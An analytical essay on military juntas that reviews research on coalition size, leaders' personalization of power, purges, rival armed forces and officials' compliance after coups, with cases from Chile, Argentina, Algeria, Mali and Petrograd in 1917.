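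Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, challenged the main tests in the 2003 book. The index of W is strongly correlated with democracy, at about 0.8, so a test has to separate the two. To separate them, the book's main analysis included only the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict. This method attributes everything that coalition size and democracy share to coalition size. Clarke and Stone prove that it gives the same estimated effect of W as leaving democracy out of the analysis.

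Clarke and Stone repeated the tests with the actual democracy and income scores. In one test, the book had reported that larger coalitions go with higher government spending, with a coefficient of 2.32, but the corrected coefficient was −4.47, meaning that larger coalitions went with lower spending. A positive effect on savings also disappeared, mainly because the original method had counted the higher savings of richer countries as an effect of coalition size. Of 70 results, 28 lost statistical significance and another five reversed direction while remaining significant. The book had also estimated that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years of life expectancy, a figure Clarke and Stone call more than four times too large.

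Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors told Clarke and Stone that they used the method because democracy is itself partly a result of coalition size (W). If so, there is a case for crediting W with the overlap between the two, since that would measure W's total effect. But the book's claim that W predicts outcomes better than democracy does would still require a test that separates them.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method in their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), but rejected the conclusion that coalition size (W) does not predict public goods and private benefits. Their new tests controlled for the parts of democracy other than W. This is reasonable, but it requires deciding which parts of democracy belong to W. The index of W consists largely of ratings of how open and competitive politics is, which many people would call democracy.

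The measurement problem is worse for juntas. The index of W has only five possible values and the index of S has three, so they cannot show whether a ruler has gone from needing 100 officers to needing ten, the change that matters most after a coup. Closing parliament can also change a junta's score for S, even if the same officers could still remove the leader. The book calls its measures "crude and primitive" but considers them good enough to test the theory's broad predictions.

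Clarke and Stone also report that the measures of W and W/S are correlated at 0.99, so researchers cannot use these data to separate the effect of needing few supporters from the effect of being able to replace them easily. The theory's explanation of loyalty depends on that distinction. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of W/S, they found 10 significant results against the theory, 2 in its favour and 17 that were not significant. They accept that the theory could still be right and the data at fault.

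Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), doubt that the concepts of selectorate theory are much use in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or meaningless. A constitution or party rulebook may specify who chooses the leader and how many votes he needs. After a coup there may be no such rule, and the number of supporters he needs depends on who would fight and who would stay in barracks. Outsiders often learn this only when he falls. Paul-Henri Damiba clearly had too few supporters when he was overthrown in Burkina Faso on 30 September 2022, but the day before, nobody could have worked out from a list of his ministers how many he needed.

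## Sharing power inside a junta, and how one member comes to dominate

Junta members are often as uncertain as outside observers about how much support their leader has, and they cannot be sure how many troops would follow them if they moved against him. The political scientist Milan Svolik built a model of dictatorship on this uncertainty, first in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and then in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

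Svolik starts from the count that Egorov and Sonin cite, in which regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means. His book gives the years as 1946 to 2008, not 1945 to 2002. Of the rest, popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left by a regular procedure, so it does not mean that insiders remove two-thirds of all dictators. Svolik also calls any removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so his count includes Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced as Soviet leader in 1964. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* that soldiers played a part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period.

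### How a leader escapes his partners

A new leader often begins as first among equals. His partners have to let him sign appointments, read intelligence reports and spend money, because someone has to do these jobs. He can use those powers to take slightly more control than they agreed to, for example by giving a friend command of a garrison.

When a junta's leader appoints a friend to a post, his partners can't tell whether he is trying to gain power or the friend is simply the best candidate. They can punish the leader only by removing him, and they may be killed if the rebellion fails, so they let doubtful cases pass. Each one leaves the leader a little stronger, which makes the next rebellion less likely to succeed.

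A numerical example, much simpler than Svolik's own model, shows where this can lead. Suppose that the partners lose 3 units from each power grab by the leader and 15 from a failed rebellion, while a successful rebellion reverses the grab and leaves them with no loss. If r is the chance that a rebellion fails and q is the chance that the leader has made a grab, the partners gain by rebelling only if 15r is less than 3q.

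Suppose r starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each unpunished grab. At first, the partners will rebel if they are more than 25% sure that the leader has cheated. After one grab they must be more than 50% sure, and after two, more than 75%. After three, r is 20%, and they have nothing to gain from rebelling even if they are certain that the leader has cheated.

Early on, a leader's partners may therefore overthrow him because of a suspicion that is probably wrong, while later he can break the bargain openly. Partners who think ahead would rebel sooner than in the example, since stopping one power grab also prevents the next. But if they miss the early grabs, rebellion can still become too dangerous.

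Svolik calls a ruler whose partners can still threaten him a contested autocrat, and one whose partners no longer can an established autocrat. He expects few rulers to become established. For example, a leader who needs three successful power grabs, and has a 60% chance of succeeding at each, will complete all three about one time in five. *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik's chapter on the model, opens with Joseph Stalin, who began as an obscure figure among better-known revolutionaries and gradually defeated his rivals. Neither Stalin, Saddam Hussein nor Muammar Gaddafi lost power to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke while still in power, Hussein fell to a foreign invasion, and Gaddafi fell to an uprising.

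A ruling council can reduce the partners' doubts. If it meets on fixed days and has to approve senior appointments, the other members can see when the leader bypasses it, and they are less likely to remove an honest leader over a misunderstanding. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils make power-sharing more stable, but only while their members can still remove the leader. Svolik points out that China's rules of collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions. Formal institutions did not restrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose personal followings were much larger than anyone else's.

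### Measuring one man's power

Personalization is the shift of power from the ruling group to one leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure it with eight indicators, which Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divide into a military and a civilian half. The military indicators record whether the leader

- personally controls the security apparatus
- promotes officers for their loyalty
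- creates a guard or paramilitary force of his own
- imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

The civilian indicators record whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, whether he has founded a new party, whether he chooses the party's executive committee, and whether that committee is missing or only approves his decisions.

Item response theory, a statistical method also used to score tests, turns the eight answers into a score between 0 and 1. It gives more weight to the questions that best separate dominant leaders from constrained ones.

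The score can change every year, which is an advantage over labels such as "military" and "personalist" that cover a regime's whole life. Svolik had objected that such labels make it hard to say when a military regime becomes a personal one. The score's main weakness is that it records what a leader has done, which may differ from what his colleagues could still stop him from doing.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the indicators to trace the order in which dictators took these steps between 1950 and 2010. Most dictators began with appointments. Of the 466 dictators, 139 first moved to control the military by promoting loyal officers alone, and 84% of those 139 did so in their first year. The average score rises quickly in a leader's early years and more slowly after about twenty years.

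### Why divided groups lose control sooner

How much power a leader can take from his partners depends heavily on whether they can act together. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a group already split into factions when it seizes power will have trouble restraining its leader. Its members can't credibly threaten to remove him, because each faction distrusts the others. He can also bargain with them one at a time and so win their support with fewer concessions.

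Suppose a leader needs the support of two of three factions and has 90 units of benefits to distribute. If the three bargain as a bloc, they can threaten to leave together and might get 60 among them. If he deals with each separately, a faction that asks for 20 risks losing its place to one that will accept 15. When he expels one, the others have little reason to object, because they are still better off inside than out and may take over its ministries.

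Geddes and colleagues' main example is a civilian, Islam Karimov, who led Soviet Uzbekistan and then ruled the independent country until his death in 2016. He was not a clan leader himself, and the regional clans that backed him thought of him as their puppet. In 1991 he banned the Communist Party, through which the clans had shared out posts. When he then abolished the vice-presidency, held by his most dangerous rival, and arrested some of the rival's allies, the other clans did nothing.

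Karimov backed down when a threat was credible. In 1998 he dismissed Ismoil Jurabekov, Uzbekistan's most powerful clan leader, but reinstated him a few months later, after surviving an assassination attempt that people attributed to Jurabekov. Karimov dismissed him for good in 2004.

A disciplined group can resist together, so its leader has to take its threats seriously. Officers from professional armies also tend to like rules. Before the coup, when the future leader still needs all of them and can't refuse, they may agree on term limits and consultation. Geddes and colleagues report that their data fit this argument. Unity is hard to judge in advance, though, and a researcher looking back may call a group united because it restrained its leader. Even a united group may do nothing if it is large, since each of twenty colonels can wait for another to take the risk.

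### How long personal regimes last, and how they end

Leaders who gather more power tend to stay longer, but it is hard to tell how much longer they stay because of that power. In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, dictators who promoted loyal officers and took no further step against the military lasted 5.7 years on average. The 11 who promoted loyal officers first and later took personal control of the security apparatus lasted 17.5 years. But the second step came an average of six years after the first, and many leaders fell before they could have taken it, so those who took it would have lasted longer on average even if it had no effect.

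Personalization should also lengthen military rule for a more direct reason. Officers who can still constrain their leader can decide to return the army to barracks, but they lose that power once one man dominates. This may partly explain why military regimes, in which officers keep that power, are so short-lived.

Personalization also makes the regime less likely to end peacefully. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's review of earlier research links personal rule to a higher risk of state failure when the regime falls. The leader has usually weakened the army command or party that might have negotiated a handover or chosen a successor. He also has more reason to fear leaving office, because nobody can credibly promise to protect him afterwards.

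### What happens after a coup fails

*The Rush to Personalize*, by Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin, argues that if the threat of a coup restrains a leader, he should be freest just after one has failed. The failed coup exposes his enemies, and for a while few people are in a position to try again. His remaining partners also realize that they could have lost their posts if the plotters had won, so they are more willing to accept measures that protect him.

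Timoneda and colleagues tested this on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, using the personalization score and a sample of 139 failed coups. They mainly compared the same leader's scores in the three years before a failed coup and the three years after it. In a year without a coup attempt, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 on average. When he survived an attempt, it rose by 0.06, more than six times as much. In their statistical model, the predicted score rises from 0.366 at the time of the failed coup to 0.497 two years later, an increase of 36%.

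A leader who was already gaining power might have kept gaining it without a failed coup, so Timoneda and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other leaders whose scores had followed a similar path beforehand. They compared 23 leaders who survived a coup with a control drawn from 39 cases in which a coup succeeded. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' average score was 0.06 higher. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but coups eventually brought down the leaders in the comparison group, who may already have been less able to gather power.

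The paper's online appendix describes two placebo tests, which look for the same effect where the theory predicts none. If leaders merely used violence as a pretext, a failed assassination should help them as much as a failed coup. Instead, scores fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and then rose slowly. They dipped slightly after the start of a civil war and then recovered. Assassins are often outsiders working in small groups, so a leader learns little about his colleagues by catching them.

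The increase was clearest in promotions based on loyalty, military purges and control over appointments to high office. The evidence for an increase in new paramilitary forces was weaker, and there was no reliable increase in personal control of the security apparatus. A failed coup had a smaller effect over a leader's whole tenure, and most of the long-run estimates that controlled for other causes were not statistically significant at the usual level.

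### Gradually or in a rush?

Timoneda and colleagues object that Svolik's gradual path depends too much on secrecy. Partners can hardly miss a purge or a new presidential guard. But Svolik's argument does not require secrecy, because partners may see what the leader is doing and still doubt that a rebellion would succeed.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how much each path matters. The appendix's yearly data cover about 3,900 years of rule. If the 139 years with a failed coup each added 0.06 to a leader's score and the rest each added 0.009, failed coups produced about a fifth of the total increase in fewer than 4% of the years. Most of the increase would then have come in years without a failed coup. Some of that may also have come in sudden jumps, since an average of 0.009 could combine many years of no change with a few large grabs. Neither account covers a leader's first year in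 much detail, though many leaders start promoting loyal officers then.

Colonel Houari Boumédiène took power in Algeria by coup in 1965 and ruled with a 26-member Council of the Revolution. By June 1967 a faction under Colonel Tahar Zbiri outnumbered his own on the council, so Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five council members. Zbiri overestimated his support in the army and sent tanks towards Algiers a few days later, but gendarmes and air force units loyal to Boumédiène stopped them.

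Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took direct command of the armed forces. By 1970 the council had only 14 members. His score rose from 0.43 before the coup attempt to 0.59 afterwards. His earlier encroachments, which Zbiri tried to stop while he still could, seem to fit Svolik's model, but his much larger gains came after Zbiri had failed.

### Chile: a dominant president who still needed signatures

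One member dominated Chile's junta for more than sixteen years, but the others kept some power over him. Svolik names the junta as an example of a ruling body with formal rules and cites Robert Barros, whose *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) studies in detail how the junta worked.

The four members of Chile's junta were the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. They soon dropped an early understanding that the presidency would rotate among them. In June 1974 a decree gave executive power to the army commander, Augusto Pinochet, but left lawmaking and constitutional change to the junta, which had to act unanimously. Pinochet could appoint ministers and direct the secret police, but any other commander could block a change in the law.

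The air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, was Pinochet's most persistent opponent. In January 1978 Pinochet held a national vote asking Chileans to support him against criticism from the United Nations. Leigh and the navy commander, José Toribio Merino, objected, but Pinochet went ahead. In July, after Leigh told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule, Pinochet, Merino and the police commander signed a decree removing him. Most of the air force's generals left as well.

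Barros argues that Leigh's removal did not free Pinochet from his partners. The air force kept its seat, and Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, had the same veto. Pinochet had needed the other two commanders' signatures to remove Leigh, and neither had any reason to give up the unanimity rule, which protected them too. The rule survived, and the junta kept its lawmaking role under the 1980 constitution.

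The other commanders' vetoes applied to legislation and gave them much less control over what the secret police did. The army was also the largest service, so Pinochet might have won an open fight. But he would have had to fight forces with their own weapons and chains of command, and that prospect probably did more to protect the rules than the decree itself.

### Argentina: power in thirds

When Argentina's armed forces took power again in March 1976, their commanders wanted to avoid another president like General Juan Carlos Onganía. He had governed largely without consulting the services after the 1966 coup, until their commanders removed him in 1970. The armed forces therefore made a junta of the three service commanders the supreme authority and gave it the power to appoint and dismiss the president. The army, navy and air force divided government posts roughly into thirds, and each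 named three of the nine officers on a commission that reviewed legislation.

The first president, General Jorge Videla, gave up command of the army in 1978 and left office in March 1981. His successor, Roberto Viola, lasted until December, when the junta replaced him with the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri. Galtieri lost power within days of Argentina's surrender to Britain in the Falkland Islands in June 1982. The army then chose Reynaldo Bignone as president on its own, and the navy and air force withdrew from the junta in protest. Bignone handed power to an elected president in December 1983.

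The Argentine rules prevented one man from taking over, but they also carried the rivalry between the services into everyday government. The navy commander, Emilio Massera, spent much of his time working against Videla, and each service ran its own secret detention centres. In Chile, the commanders left day-to-day administration to one man and kept their vetoes over legislation. That may be one reason Chile's regime lasted more than twice as long, though Argentina also lost a war, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

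Galtieri tried to keep both the presidency and the army command, as Pinochet did, but his own generals forced him out after six months. When he fell in June 1982, he had commanded the army for only two and a half years, while Pinochet had spent almost nine years choosing which Chilean army officers to promote.

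## Purges and rival armed forces as protection against a counter-coup

Most new rulers depend from the first day on an army they did not choose, unlike Pinochet, who could spend years choosing his officers. An army strong enough to defeat rebels and foreign enemies can also remove the ruler, but if he weakens it to protect himself from his officers, he is more exposed to those other threats. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Rulers respond with coup-proofing, measures that make it harder for the armed forces to remove them. Two of the most drastic are purging officers and counterbalancing, the creation of armed units outside the regular army's command.

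### Strong enemies can make an army loyal

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that the usual reasoning leaves out what happens after the coup. A general who seizes power inherits the old ruler's enemies, and he gains little if they defeat him soon afterward.

Suppose a general values ruling the country at 1, his present position at 0.5, and death or prison at 0. A coup would succeed 80% of the time and would reduce his payoff by 0.2 whatever the result. If the army has a 90% chance of defeating the country's enemies, loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.52, so he rebels. If the enemies are stronger and the army's chance is only 50%, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup 0.20, so he stays loyal.

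A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore find a mixture of rewards and military resources that keeps the general loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army. The ruler can misjudge that mixture when the general knows more about the threat. A ruler who assumes the threat is small gives the army few resources, so it stays loyal but may lose if the threat turns out to be large. If the ruler instead assumes a large threat, fear of a coup still limits what the army gets, but it gets enough to make a coup worthwhile if the threat turns out to be small.

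McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and crises. The recent coups in Mali and Burkina Faso look like counterexamples, since officers seized power during worsening insurgencies. Their model can explain these coups if the officers thought the war was winnable under better leadership, but that assumption could explain almost any wartime coup. The model also assumes that a single general commands the whole army. A captain at the front has less to lose than a general because he gets much less from the existing order.

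Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that an army can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight an uprising or rebellion. A capable army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers may have little reason to save the ruler. Strong enemies might therefore discourage the army from staging a coup without making it willing to defend him.

### Rulers purge when officers are weak

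A purge of the army gives its victims a reason to strike first, which complicates many scholars' assumption that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is high. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers refused to obey Musharraf's replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over the main state buildings.

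Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers purge when officers are temporarily unable to strike back. Suppose officers have a 20% chance of overthrowing the ruler this year, and that chance would recover to 50% next year if he left them alone. He can purge just enough to keep next year's chance at 20%, because the officers then gain nothing by acting now. If he purges more deeply, they do better to attack at once. If their chance is 50% now and about to fall to 20% anyway, they already have reason to attack, so he cannot safely purge at all.

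Like Koga, Sudduth expects officers to be especially weak just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men supported the new ruler to overthrow the last one, so potential challengers expect to act alone. That information soon goes out of date as the ruler's supporters become disappointed or change sides.

To test this, Sudduth used news reports and country histories to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She counted dismissals and demotions as well as arrests, but only when the ruler seemed to be removing a rival, a critic or a suspected plotter. She excluded punishments of officers who had fought against him during the coup. Purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule.

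In their first year, leaders who had come to power by coup had about three times the odds of carrying out a purge that other dictators had, after allowing for income, military spending, type of regime and other differences. The gap then narrowed, and after about six years it was no longer statistically significant. Some of these purges might only have removed the old ruler's friends, but when Sudduth excluded those purges, the odds were still about 2.4 times as high. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) also finds that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have the connections and bargaining power to threaten them.

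Sudduth also reports that, in their first year, leaders who had come to power by coup had about a third of other dictators' odds of being removed by one. This seems to contradict the coup trap. Part of the explanation may be that she counts only successful coups, while Gassebner and colleagues counted every attempt. Early plots could be common but usually fail. Her comparison also controls for whether the regime has a political party. Rulers without one had about nine times the odds of falling to a coup, and many new juntas have none. A typical junta may therefore be in more danger than her comparison suggests. Damiba, for example, lasted only eight months in Burkina Faso.

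A second test compared each country's coup risk with its own usual level. When the estimated yearly risk of a successful coup fell by one percentage point, the odds of a purge rose by roughly 8 to 11%, the opposite of what the common view predicts. However, this test partly repeats the first. Nobody can observe coup risk directly, so Sudduth estimated it from a model that includes how the leader took power and how long he had ruled.

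She found that leaders who had survived a failed coup had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge. This result fits both views, because a failed coup reveals a threat and, as Timoneda and colleagues argue, also weakens the ruler's rivals.

### How rival forces stop coups and provoke them

A purge removes people who might lead a coup, while counterbalancing leaves the army in place and uses a rival armed force that plotters would have to fight. The rival force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia, as long as it is not under the army's command.

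In an earlier study of the years 1961 to 2000, Jonathan Powell expected rival forces to make plots harder to organise. His *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* found this kind of coup-proofing effective. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, instead found that rival forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed but did not make them less common. She later expanded the work into a book, using more than 2,200 sources to compile data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

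De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. She found more evidence that rival forces defeated coups by giving some soldiers a reason to resist than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new ruler to demote them or disband their unit, and plotters cannot credibly promise otherwise. Rival forces could also hinder coordination because their commanders rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guards made his capture less likely.

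A rival armed force can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, because regular officers see money and prestige going to the new force and have reason to act before it is ready to fight. De Bruin found that creating a new force raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, this was true of new popular militias and intelligence services, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

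De Bruin's country histories only partly match that division. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and survived. Modibo Keïta created a popular militia in Mali, and the army overthrew him in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah also fell in Ghana in 1966 after building up a presidential guard, which seemed a safer choice based on the statistics.

A new armed force can make coup attempts more likely but less likely to succeed, so whether it makes a ruler safer depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose he faces a 10% yearly chance of a coup attempt, and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly chance of being overthrown is 5%. If the new force raises the chance of an attempt to 14% and cuts the success rate to 30%, his risk falls to 4.2%. If the chance of an attempt rises to 20% instead, his risk is 6%, higher than it was without the force. The extra danger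 probably fades once the force is established, so a ruler who survives the first year or two may still end up safer.

De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the opposite explanation for the rise in attempts, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. Gutmann, one of Gassebner's co-authors, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would like to see whether De Bruin's result for coup success holds with other measures.

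Rival forces can also make a failed or unfinished coup much bloodier. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to do so where rival forces exist. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the 1965 attempt there, which grew into a civil war.

### What coup-proofing costs in war

An army fights best when its units train together and share information, and when local commanders can act on their own judgement. These habits would also help officers carry out a coup. A ruler who fears one therefore has reason to keep units apart, make them report to him separately and promote officers he trusts over those who win battles. During an attack, a garrison may then have to wait for orders from the palace while a better-equipped force nearby is under a different command.

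Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt tested the effect of such measures in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). They compared opponents in the same war and found that the more a state had coup-proofed its army relative to its enemy, the worse that army fought. The comparison makes sense because an army's performance depends on whom it is fighting. But rulers who fear their officers often have other problems, such as ethnic divisions in the ranks, that would also make an army fight badly. The study covers only wars between states, while most recent juntas are fighting insurgents.

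McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers should promote incompetent officers. A ruler who wants a less dangerous army can give a capable general fewer troops, which costs less than giving an incompetent one a larger force. This works only if capable officers are as loyal as incompetent ones. A new ruler with few trusted friends may not find enough men who are both capable and loyal.

Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) suggest that purges could offset some of the harm they do by deterring unrest, because removing powerful officers shows the ruler's opponents that he can identify his enemies and get rid of them. Purges would probably do less to deter insurgents who are already fighting and can see that the army has lost its best commanders.

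Niger's army is divided between General Tchiani's presidential guard and the regular units. allAfrica reports that the guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings since the 2023 coup, while regular units lose men at the front. Replacing the chief of staff, as Tchiani did after the August 2026 mutiny, does not give those units ammunition or relief. A battalion holding the front line is also harder to dismiss than a disloyal general.

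### Mali's purges since August 2025

Mali's junta began a wave of arrests in Bamako on 10 August 2025, accusing soldiers of trying to destabilise the country. Those arrested included two generals, Abass Dembélé, whom the troops respected, and Néma Sagara. State television showed photographs of 11 accused soldiers. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, says that the authorities later arrested several dozen more. The military court in Bamako opened an investigation into an attack on the constitution.

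In October 2025 the junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, signed decrees expelling several of the accused officers from the armed forces. At the end of December another decree forced several high-ranking officers, including a former intelligence chief, to retire, according to allAfrica.

The plot remains an allegation by the junta. By August 2026 the accused soldiers had spent a year in detention, during which investigators questioned them twice. They denied taking part in any coup attempt, and no court had tried them. The only person reported convicted was a French intelligence officer who worked at the embassy in Bamako. Police arrested him on 13 August 2025, and in June 2026 a court sentenced him to 20 years for endangering state security. His conviction does not prove what the Malian soldiers did, especially since the judges work under the government that made the accusation.

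The expulsions before any trial count as a purge under Sudduth's rules whether or not the plot was real, because she includes officers whom the ruler only suspects. But we can't tell from this case whether rulers purge when they are in danger or when they are safe. Goïta was responding to a threat if Dembélé was planning a coup, but otherwise he may have used a quiet period to remove a popular general.

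The defence leadership changed again in 2026, this time because of the war. Defence Minister Sadio Camara died in the insurgent attacks of 25 April, and Goïta took over the ministry himself in early May. On 6 May he made General Élisée Jean Dao, deputy chief of staff since October 2025, head of the armed forces (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Dao replaced Oumar Diarra, who became minister delegate at the defence ministry, under Goïta.

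Goïta's reasons for these appointments are not public. Filling a dead minister's post is not a purge, and Diarra kept a senior position. But Camara had been a partner since the first coup and had his own ministry, which Goïta now holds along with the presidency and the supreme command.

Goïta met his service chiefs on 24 November 2026, praised the army's growing strength, and told them to strengthen the chain of command and improve coordination between the forces. Coup-proofing tends to damage both, but an army that had just suffered a coordinated attack on several cities might have needed the same instructions even without a purge.

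## Why officials obey, resist or leave after a seizure of power

A loyal army can guard the ministries, but it can't run most of them, so new rulers still depend on the officials they inherit.

The German sociologist Max Weber expected those officials to carry on, arguing that a trained bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. His example was France, where governments fell repeatedly in the nineteenth century while the administration stayed much the same. Part of the reason is what officials want from their jobs, which Weber (1922), in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, lists as a secure position, orderly promotion and provision for old age. Any ruler who keeps paying them can offer these. *Max Weber*, a lecture on his theory, points out that officials still need someone outside the bureaucracy to set policy and, if necessary, back them with force; a general can do this as well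 as a president can.

The Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* sets out the view of Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent action, that a ruler's bureaucracy, army and police all depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw. In *The Anti-Coup*, Sharp and Jenkins list Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991 as places where coups were defeated. Zunes (2016), in *The Power of Noncooperation in Reversing the Illegitimate Overthrow of Governments*, argues that even if coup leaders win over the central ministries, they don't control the country while local governments and the population refuse to cooperate.

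Weber and Sharp can both be right, since Weber describes what officials usually do and Sharp describes what they could do if enough of them acted together. Acting together is difficult because each official has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

### The official's choice

Suppose a tax official thinks the new government is illegal and would give up two months' pay to avoid working for it. If the new rulers catch him refusing, he will lose his job, which he values at 24 months' pay. His expected loss from refusing is 24 months' pay multiplied by his chance of being caught. He complies only if that loss is more than two months' pay, which means his chance of being caught must be more than 1 in 12, or about 8%.

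If many others also refuse, however, an official who is caught may escape punishment. Suppose the ministry has 3,000 officials and the ruler can replace only 100 of them. If 300 refuse, each runs a 1 in 3 risk of dismissal, and our official is better off going back to work. If 1,500 refuse, the risk falls to 1 in 15, and he is better off staying out. The tipping point is 1,200 refusals. The ministry can therefore be fully staffed or nearly empty, without any change in its officials' opinions, depending on what they expect one another to do.

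A ruler can break such a strike by announcing whom he will dismiss first. If he names 100 department heads, each faces near-certain dismissal if they stay out, and so has good reason to return. If they return, he still has his replacements and can name the next 100. This works only if he knows who the strikers are and they believe his threat.

Pensions increase what an official can lose. A man close to retirement, whose pension is worth another 96 months' pay, would lose 120 months' pay in total and should comply at any risk above 1 in 60. But this holds only if he believes the new rulers will still be in power to pay the pension.

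An official may also fear that the old government will return and punish collaborators. Suppose he sees a 1 in 4 chance that it returns, and expects that anyone who served the junta would then lose 12 months' pay. Refusing is now worth five months' pay to him instead of two. The old government would probably also reinstate anyone the junta had dismissed, so his expected loss from dismissal falls from 24 months' pay to 18. He now complies only if the risk of dismissal exceeds 5 in 18, or about 28%. A 1 in 4 chance of restoration thus more than triples the risk he will accept, which gives new rulers a strong reason to look permanent from the first day.

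How much an official values refusing depends partly on whether he believes the new rulers are legal. One who is strongly committed to legality might value refusing at ten months' pay, and would then hold out until the risk passed 42%. Another may stop objecting as soon as the orders arrive on the correct form, properly signed.

### What a ruler can see

When officials strike openly, the ruler can see within hours who is missing. His problem is how many are on strike, as when officials in Myanmar joined the Civil Disobedience Movement after the 2021 coup. A resignation is also visible, but the motive may not be, because officials can cite ill health. Officials who resign are beyond further discipline at work, and the ruler loses their skills.

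Slow work is much harder to detect, because a hostile official and a careful one can behave alike. In 1917 officials at Russia's post and telegraph ministry rejected a document signed by Lenin because it had no seal or file number. According to *The History of the Civil War in the U.S.S.R.*, an official Soviet history, Lenin laughed and said they were quite right. Sabotage leaves visible damage, but the ruler may not know who caused it or whether it was an accident. He usually learns of a leak only when the information appears somewhere, and then everyone who had access is a suspect.

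In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), a study of American public employees, John Brehm and Scott Gates distinguish shirking from sabotage. Some officials shirk because they would rather not work, and others because they oppose the policy. Saboteurs actively work against it. Brehm and Gates found that officials' own attitudes to their work and the influence of colleagues influenced their conduct more than supervision did. Supervision may matter more under a junta, because the supervisors they studied worked in a democracy and could not have subordinates killed.

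The tax official in the example would not strike alone, because the ruler would certainly notice. He might still deliberately lose files if he thought the chance of being caught was only 5%. Punishing open refusal can therefore lead officials who would have gone on strike to work slowly or sabotage their work instead, and a ruler who judges obedience by attendance will overestimate how many people are obeying him. Machine monitoring could reduce that error by recording what officials do all day.

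### Petrograd, 1917

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, on 7 November 1917 (25 October in the Russian calendar of the time). Although a party led this insurrection rather than the army, the Bolsheviks faced the same problem as military coup leaders the next morning. Lenin's new government, the Council of People's Commissars, could issue decrees and had armed men, but it had almost no staff.

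O'Donnell (2017), in *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State*, describes delegations of five or six revolutionaries arriving to take over ministries with thousands of employees. Professional unions organised a strike by officials in Petrograd, where the state had employed around 70,000 people just before the First World War. Nobody counted the strikers, but archival records suggest that most offices took part in some way. Many officials stayed at home, while some came in and did nothing. Many took the keys to safes, account numbers, files and ciphers when they left. Couriers and caretakers mostly stayed at their posts.

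Officials who went on strike against the Bolsheviks said which government they would obey. Delo Naroda's *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a newspaper report from the first week after the coup, says food ministry employees recognised only the Provisional Government, which the Bolsheviks had just overthrown. Education officials would wait for a legal government, and finance officials for a national one. Foreign ministry staff laughed when Leon Trotsky introduced himself as the new minister, and they went home despite his order to return to work.

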